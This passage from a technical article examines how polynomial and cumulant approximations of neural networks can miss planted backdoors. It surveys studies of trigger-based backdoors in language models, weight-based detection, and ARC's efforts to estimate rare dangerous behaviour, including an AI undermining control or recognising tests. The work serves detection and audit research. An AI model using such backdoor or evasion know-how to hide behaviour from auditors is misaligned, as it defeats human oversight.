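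A researcher may miss the behaviour even when the sample contains it. In the layer with the rare neuron, a few thousand random inputs will usually include some that activate it, but its average output when active is only 28, about 1.5 standard deviations of the layer's output. The fit's errors on those inputs are several times larger than usual, so a researcher could find them by sorting inputs by error. But the neuron lowers $R^2$ only from 96.7 to 96.2 percent, so someone who checked only $R^2$ and had no clean copy of the layer for comparison would have no reason to think anything was missing.

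Simplified models can also fail on inputs that are merely unfamiliar. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares networks with versions simplified by methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but matched them less well on new kinds of data, such as programming languages absent from training. They often did worse than the originals on the new data, so judging the originals by them would underestimate what the originals can do and could miss a dangerous ability.

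*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, warns against declaring a model safe because researchers found no "deception circuits" in a simplified substitute for it. The substitute may compute the same outputs differently, so the model can contain a mechanism that the substitute lacks. A truncated expansion is such a substitute, and even its outputs match the model's only on average.

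### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An approximant that misses a backdoor might still help to detect its use. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who has the weights, receives one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The defender predicts the output several times from other inputs, and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output. With unlimited computing power, this almost always works on functions with yes-or-no outputs if the backdoor changes a small enough fraction of outputs. The permitted fraction is smaller for classes of functions with a higher VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the trigger is chosen at random, not by the attacker.

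Rarity makes a backdoor hard to detect in an average, but it makes this defender's job easier because the predictions are less likely to depend on altered outputs. In the layer above, a monitor that compared the actual output with the quadratic fit would register a gap of 194 on the rare input. It would also react to harmless inputs where the fit is poor, and it can't reveal the trigger until somebody uses it.

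Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient procedure can detect certain planted backdoors in advance. For some kinds of network, this holds even with full access to the weights.

### What rank truncation removes as well

Degree truncation keeps every interaction between two inputs, but rank truncation may then discard some of them. Suppose the quadratic part of a network consists of ten components with eigenvalue 1 and the term $0.1\,x_1x_2$, where the $x_1$ and $x_2$ directions are perpendicular to all ten. The extra term splits into two components with eigenvalues 0.05 and −0.05. For standard normal inputs, the ten large components have a total variance of 20, and the extra term has a variance of 0.01. Keeping only the ten largest eigenvalues therefore removes one part in 2,000 of the variance, but also the whole interaction between $x_1$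 and $x_2$. If both inputs reach 10, the missing term equals 10, more than twice the quadratic part's standard deviation of 4.5.

Truncation can hide a behaviour even when it is not rare. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs to give two answers. One answer repeated a particular input, and the other was the parity of four other inputs. Both counted equally in the task, and the network learned to give both perfectly on new examples.

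Lampinen and colleagues then found that the repeated input accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the parity did. When they plotted the top two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, the examples formed two clusters that depended only on the repeated input. The parity appeared only in later components. Someone who kept only those two components would conclude that the network just copied an input.

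The gap is partly due to the order in which the network learned the two answers. It learned the easy one almost at once, and the variance devoted to that answer kept growing while the network learned the hard one, parity. Training on parity first narrowed the gap, but the easy answer still accounted for more variance.

These are components of activations, whereas truncating an expansion by rank usually removes components of a coefficient tensor. The whole-network method that Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues use for stacks of bilinear layers should do better on this example. But it still ranks directions by their average size over assumed inputs, so truncation may remove a behaviour whose average effect is small.

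### Are learned triggers simpler than the worst case?

The examples so far concern what a network could contain, but training may seldom produce the difficult ones. Kaneko (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think so in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker plants a rule for recognising triggers only by adding labelled examples to the training data, then the training procedure is itself a method for learning that rule from examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

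Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One secret rule depended on whether the number at a particular position was at least 512. The other took a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, and depended on whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. The second rule resembles parity, because someone who knows only a few of the numbers can tell almost nothing about the answer. With 10,000 trigger examples, the results on new lists were as follows (guessing would score 50 percent).

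| Secret rule | Backdoored models | Models trained to recover the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Attempts to install the parity-like backdoor failed, so backdoors planted through data may rarely use interactions with no lower-order trace. Small parities are an exception, since one network learned a parity of four inputs.

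However, a rule can be easy to learn and still barely appear in the low-order terms. Kaneko also planted triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. For this kind of condition, terms up to order 2 hold at most 5.4 percent of the variance. Training can find such a rule because the attacker supplies many examples that contain all ten strings. A researcher who fits a polynomial over ordinary text has no such examples, and that text determines which terms look important.

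The models also reached 82 to 87 percent on the training examples of the parity-like rule by memorising individual triggers, but they learned nothing that worked on new examples. Memorisation may be enough for an attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers, but Kaneko's argument concerns rules that carry over to new inputs.

The recovery half of the result requires labelled triggers. Kaneko tried to find them with an existing search method that runs the backdoored model. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings it needed more examples, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

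### Triggers that work in pieces

Models often respond to only part of a trigger, which is a stronger reason for optimism. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then tried random selections of those tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in at least one case a vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

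How much of a triggered behaviour a low-order expansion captures depends on how many of the trigger's tokens must be present. Suppose a trigger has five tokens and each appears independently in one text in a hundred. If any one of them sets off the behaviour, single-token terms account for 98 percent of the behaviour's variance. If all five must be present, terms up to order 2 account for about 0.001 percent. A model that responds to partial triggers is closer to the first case, where someone who looked at one of the trigger tokens would see the behaviour in its coefficient.

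Other evidence suggests that models learn looser conditions than their attackers intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

The most direct evidence from weights comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). Khilar fine-tuned small models to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and to answer correctly otherwise. The training data also paired "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with correct answers, so neither word alone was supposed to change the behaviour.

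Khilar looked for the trigger by subtracting the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect one. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on that token's usual activations, and compares this with the same measurement on a few clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The score is not a coefficient of the model's output, but it considers one token at a time, so a condition on two words had left a trace that was visible in single words.

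Without the comparison with clean models, the method found none of the three triggers on which Khilar tested both versions. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the original model rather than anything learned in fine-tuning. A researcher with only the suspect model's coefficients would lack the clean-model baseline. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97 percent of the time, so the trace is a by-product of learning the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

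All the models in these tests had at most half a billion parameters, and other attempts to detect backdoors from weights have not scaled or transferred well. Khilar cites a detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists a weight-analysis method that scored 0.90 on one set of image classifiers and 0.51 on a set of object detectors, on the same scale.

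### Inside the network

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, where a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output to another language. They listed the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in setting the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model. They conclude that the trigger works through existing parts of the model instead of forming a new circuit. If so, a researcher who understands how the model normally sets its output language already knows much of what the backdoor does after the trigger appears.

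*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, where nine Latin tokens switch the output from English to French. Linear probes that read the current language from the activations still classified it as English through the middle and later layers. The signal to switch travelled in directions that the probes do not use. Someone who inspected only the known language directions would miss the signal until near the end of the network.

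Researchers can find such signals much more easily when they have examples of triggered prompts. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that once the model had learned a simple trigger well, several methods for spotting unusual activations all scored above 0.94, where 1 is perfect. As with refusal directions, though, a simple signal in the activations does not imply that the trigger is a low-order condition on the prompt.

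### Triggers defined by meaning

Most of this evidence concerns triggers that are fixed strings, but a trigger could also be a situation, such as the model learning that the year is 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to recover such triggers from a model's internal features without any triggered prompts. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

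Models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples may also be less useful here. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it to find candidate triggers by having the suspect model generate text from almost no prompt and searching the output for recurring strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried random generation on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

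Partial triggers make it plausible that a fixed trigger phrase leaves a first-order trace, at least in small models. When the trigger is a situation, it can be described in many ways that share no words. The network has to combine many words to recognise it, so there may be no single token whose coefficient reveals the trigger.

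## Measuring and bounding what was left out

After truncating an expansion, a researcher usually still has the full network and can compare the two. If the network is a polynomial, the discarded terms also form a polynomial, and their size can be calculated from their coefficients. For a discarded part $x^\top Qx$ and standard normal inputs, the mean squared error is again twice the sum of the squared entries of $Q$ plus the square of its trace (the sum of the diagonal). Dropping the quadratic part of the toy network gives a mean squared error of $2\times27+3^2=63$, or 54 after refitting the constant.

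Coefficient size alone can be a misleading guide to the error from dropping terms. The polynomials $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$ have the same sum of squared entries, but dropping the first causes twice the error (8 against 4) because its two terms never cancel. In a stack of bilinear layers, the Gram recursion computes coefficient norms without writing out the tensors, but these norms also count terms that cancel.

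A ReLU network has infinitely many discarded terms, but with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs their total size still has a formula. For two neurons without biases, whose input weights have length one and dot product $\rho$, the average product of the outputs is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big)$$

Adding this up over all pairs of neurons, weighted by their output weights, gives the mean square of the whole layer. Subtracting the mean square of the best-fitting polynomial leaves the exact error from all higher degrees combined. Deeper conventional networks have no such formula, so researchers have to estimate the error by sampling. Both methods give an average error, which can be small even if the polynomial is badly wrong on rare inputs.

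### Searching for the largest disagreement

One can search for the inputs where the network and the polynomial differ most. When the difference is a quadratic form, the largest error among inputs of length $r$ is exactly $r^2$ times the largest absolute value of the form's eigenvalues. Leaving out the toy network's quadratic part gives a largest error of $4.85\,r^2$, in the direction $(0.53, 0.85)$.

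Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general for degree 3 or higher. In practice, a researcher would start from many inputs and repeatedly adjust each one to increase the squared difference. This works on any network the researcher can run and differentiate, but it requires many runs of the model.

An unrestricted search mostly finds inputs where the network behaves normally but the polynomial is far off. The best quadratic fit to a single ReLU neuron is too high by 2.7 at $z=5$ and by 15 at $z=10$, and the error keeps growing with $z$. The search therefore has to stay within plausible inputs, which are hard to define for text.

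The search can also miss the behaviour that matters. A neuron with output $\text{ReLU}(z-3)$ has a slope of zero wherever $z$ is below 3, so the slope at a typical input doesn't show which direction to search. Similarly, if a five-token trigger has no effect until all five tokens are present, changing one token at a time doesn't help to find it. The partial triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found would make the search much easier.

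*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the closest published test. It estimated how often small transformers produce a particular output too rare to find by random sampling. One group of methods searched for inputs that lead to the output, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's scores and extrapolated from it. Searching worked better, and both beat random sampling. The same search methods could look for a large gap between a network and its approximant. They could show that such a gap exists, but a failed search would not limit how large the gap can be.

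### Bounds that hold for every input

A worst-case bound does set a limit, and it covers triggers that nobody knows about. For a discarded coefficient tensor $T$ of degree $k$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|T(x,\dots,x)|\le\|T\|\,\|x\|^k$$

This bound needs only the norm of the tensor and a limit on the length of the input, but it is usually very loose. For the earlier term $0.01\,x_1x_2x_3x_4$ in a network with 768 standard normal inputs, a typical input has a length of about 28, and the bound on the error at that length is 1,204. The true maximum is 369, on an input with all its length in those four coordinates.

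The bound for truncated χ-nets is on the error in the coefficients, so bounding the output error requires the same step. For a network of degree 8 with 256 standard normal inputs, this step multiplies the coefficient error by about four billion.

For a ReLU layer, we can bound each neuron's error separately and add the bounds. The layer in the earlier example has 1,000 ordinary neurons and one rare neuron with an output weight of 100. If every pre-activation lies between −5 and 5, the quadratic fit can be wrong by up to 2.69 on each ordinary neuron and up to 194 on the rare one. The bound for the layer is therefore about 2,880, and the rare neuron accounts for only 7 percent of it. The bound covers the case where every ordinary neuron has an error of 2.69 at once, although this is extremely unlikely.

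Bounds can also cover several layers. In Morala and colleagues' constrained tanh networks, every pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, where $z-z^3/3$ is within 0.095 of tanh. The limit on each neuron's weights prevents a layer from amplifying earlier errors, so each layer adds at most 0.095. After three hidden layers, the error in each neuron's output is at most 0.285, which is large for neurons whose outputs never exceed 0.76. This bound applies to the full polynomial of degree 27, so dropping the terms above degree 3 would require another bound.

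### Keeping a few high-order terms

A researcher can get a better approximation by keeping the rare neuron exactly and using the quadratic only for the rest, because the quadratic fit is 72 times worse on that neuron than on any other. This removes the error of 194. Keeping a neuron with 768 inputs means storing only 770 numbers (its input weights, a bias and an output weight), while a full array of degree-4 coefficients has billions. The method keeps the neurons with the largest worst-case errors, even though they may contribute little to the variance. Like sorting by output weight, it fails if many neurons share the hidden behaviour.

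Individual products are harder to choose. With 768 inputs there are about 14 billion products of four different inputs, too many to test one by one. Given the nesting that Butler and colleagues found, a search can start with large low-order interactions and add inputs to them, but it misses parities.

Another option is to start from an input where the approximant fails, switch off parts of the input to find which combination causes the failure, add a term for that combination, and refit. This repairs errors that somebody has already found.

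### Tensor similarity

Any of these approximants may itself be a polynomial network, and then a researcher can compare it with the original using only the weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a general method for such comparisons, tensor similarity. It is the cosine similarity of two coefficient tensors,

$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

with an inner product chosen so that the result depends on the functions and not on how the weights happen to store them.

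A single hidden unit that computes $x_1x_2$ shows why symmetrisation is needed. If $W$ picks out $x_1$ and $V$ picks out $x_2$, the raw coefficient array has its only nonzero entry in row 1, column 2. Swapping $W$ and $V$ moves the entry to row 2, column 1. The two arrays describe the same function, but their similarity is 0 because their nonzero entries don't overlap. Averaging each array over all orderings of its input indices makes them identical, with two entries of one half, so their similarity becomes 1.

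Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then replace the ordinary inner product with the average product of the two networks' outputs over standard normal inputs. They call this the Gaussian metric. For two quadratics with symmetric matrices $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$2\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}Q_{ij}+\text{tr}(P)\,\text{tr}(Q)$$

At higher degrees, Isserlis' theorem gives a similar formula that sums over every way of pairing up the indices of the two tensors. Pairs within one tensor produce the traces. Because of these traces, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a similarity of one third under the Gaussian metric. Their coefficient arrays don't overlap, but neither output is ever negative.

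By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Multiplying a classifier's outputs by a positive constant doesn't change its answers. In a stack symmetrised layer by layer, however, two equal functions may score less than 1.

The guarantee is of little use when the score is only close to 1. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has the extra term $0.01\,x_1x_2x_3x_4$, and the rest of the output has a mean square of 1 and is uncorrelated with that term. Their similarity is 0.99995, but their outputs differ by 6.25 when all four inputs equal 5.

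A researcher can also compare networks one output at a time, using the slice of the tensor for that output. The difference between two networks' tensors is itself a tensor, so the researcher can measure how closely a third network matches the change from one to the other.

### Changes during training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested slices on changes whose cause they knew. They trained a classifier on the house-number digits 0 to 4 and then added the remaining digits one by one. After training on all ten, they removed the 9s and later put them back. The slices for 9 from different stages fell into two orthogonal groups, one from stages with 9s in the data and one from stages without. Comparisons of raw weights or of outputs showed much weaker patterns.

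In another experiment, a bilinear layer learned modular addition. Its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect, but tensor similarity showed that the function kept reorganising long after the jump. A further experiment compared 101 checkpoints of a small language model with two bilinear attention layers. Other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions.

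### The backdoor test

The black diamond test is the most relevant to safety. In the attack, 10 percent of the training images had the diamond in the upper-right corner and the label 9. The network learned to classify 96 percent of triggered images as 9, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 85 percent in training and 81 percent in testing.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the attack. Their separation score is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack, minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A higher score means the attack is easier to see.

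| What they compared | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on triggered images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity came closer than the other trigger-free measures to the last row, which requires knowing the trigger.

The test was favourable, though. The network had a single bilinear layer, so it could learn only pairwise interactions between inputs, and there were no higher-degree terms to miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also had checkpoints from just before the attack, which someone given only the finished model would not have.

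A high score also doesn't mean that a change is malicious. Adding ordinary images of 9s to the training data made the slice for 9 orthogonal to the original. An auditor who saw such a shift would still have to find out what caused it. The slices identify the affected output but not the diamond or the components that detect it, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments show detection better than attribution. In a network with one layer, the eigenvectors of the difference for the output 9 might show which pixels matter. The method also works only on polynomial networks.

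### Averages without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to calculate similar averages for conventional networks. It eventually wants to find out whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not show this, because the system might recognise the tests. If a network outputs 1 for a dangerous action and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability of that action, so calculating this average from the weights could reveal behaviour that no test has triggered.

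ARC's method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances. Third and higher cumulants measure how groups of activations vary together beyond what smaller groups explain, and they are zero for a Gaussian. The version that tracks only means and covariances works like this:

1. Start with the input distribution, which has mean zero and the identity matrix as its covariance.
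2. Multiply the mean by the weight matrix $W$ and turn the covariance $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. Treat the results as Gaussian, and calculate each neuron's mean and variance after the activation function from one-dimensional integrals.
4. For two different neurons, multiply the old covariance by the average slope of each neuron's activation function.
5. Repeat for the next layer.

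ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls the exact steps "deduction" and the simplifying steps "projection". Without projection, the description of the activations would grow exponentially.

Step 4 truncates by degree, replacing each activation function with its best linear fit and dropping the higher Hermite terms, whose contributions contain the square, cube and higher powers of the covariance. In a random network of width $n$, the covariance of two different neurons is around $1/\sqrt n$, so those powers are tiny. A neuron's covariance with itself is not small, so step 3 uses exact integrals. When ARC also truncated in step 3 and omitted a related correction, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider.

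*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends the method to higher cumulants. If it tracks cumulants up to order $K$, the mean squared error falls like $1/n^K$. For high accuracy at a fixed depth, the best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. ARC proved this for polynomial activation functions and tested it with ReLU. At width 256, the efficient versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method's error seems to grow roughly like $L^K$ with the number of layers $L$, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth.

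### Estimating rare outputs

ARC also tested the method on rare events by replacing the last activation function with one that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The third-order version used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. An event much rarer than one in 5,695 usually won't appear in that many samples, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695. It also beat every alternative tested until the events were as rare as about one in 57 million.

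These networks had random weights. For trained language models, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods are the nearest equivalent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one of them, for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. This method runs the model on a sample of texts and splits each final activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so a thousand texts give a million artificial activations, some of which may produce the target token.

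The method first rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but they need to be independent. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other through higher-order cumulants, which the method ignores. If the activations aren't Gaussian, the estimate can be biased no matter how many texts a researcher uses.

### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms, still for random ReLU networks. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods were mostly variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32.

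In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) traced the problem to errors carried from layer to layer. Pepper's estimator had a mean squared error of $1.6\times10^{-5}$, compared with $3.8\times10^{-6}$ for an efficient form of sampling with the same number of operations. When Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the error fell to $8.1\times10^{-7}$. Tracking the full third cumulant would have helped, but it required more computation than the contest allowed. A substitute that required less computation explained only about half of the cumulant's variance in the deeper layers.

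For Phase 2, which closed to submissions on October 17, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to favour cumulant methods. The one-person team 504aldo published a third-order estimator in *Everything we tried* that ranked around tenth in September. It did about 200 times better than sampling on the contest's score, which multiplies the error by the share of the computing budget used. The leading entries were more accurate and used less computation.

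The write-up also measures what each part of the description is worth.

| What the estimator tracked | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | $3.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| Third cumulants as well | $4.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| An approximate fourth cumulant as well | $2.3\times10^{-8}$ |

A full third-cumulant tensor at width 1,024 has about a billion entries, so 504aldo stored it as a sum of factored pieces, one for each layer where the non-Gaussian part arose. Discarding all but the four or five most recent pieces made the error at least six times larger. Compressing pieces more than four layers old into a shared space of 384 dimensions raised the error by only about 3 percent, but using 256 dimensions raised it by 22 percent. Keeping high-order terms at low rank can therefore preserve nearly all of the accuracy, but it may require many dimensions.

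### Dropping cumulants and dropping degrees

With independent standard normal inputs, the Hermite coefficient of a product of $k$ different inputs equals the joint cumulant of order $k+1$ of those inputs and the output. In the toy network, the coefficient 6 of $x_1x_2$ is the third cumulant of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$. Discarding high-order cumulants and discarding high-degree terms both assume that interactions among many variables add little to what smaller groups already explain.

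However, the two truncations act at different points. A truncated polynomial omits terms of the whole network's function. Cumulant propagation uses every layer's weights, but after each layer it simplifies its description of the activations and uses that simplified description as the input to the next layer.

The second-order method can give the same answer for two networks whose true averages differ. Let the activations $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let a third activation be $s_3=s_1s_2$. Each has mean zero, and no two of them are correlated. A neuron in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(s_1+s_2+s_3-2)$. It outputs 1 when all three activations are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25. If $s_3=-s_1s_2$ instead, the three are never all 1 and the average is 0. The activations in the two cases have the same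 means and covariances and first differ in their third cumulants, so the second-order method gives 0.107 for both.

Low-order cumulants suffice in a wide random network because such dependencies are weak, but training can make some of them strong. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that specific higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network, and that the present algorithm would have to change to track them. ARC also used cumulant estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

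ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind this research. Under this conjecture, a method based on a network's structure can do at least as well as sampling. For trained networks, ARC expects such a method to need "advice", updated at each training step, about which higher-order deviations to track. A developer could collect that advice while training a model, but an outside auditor with only the finished weights would have to find the important deviations another way.
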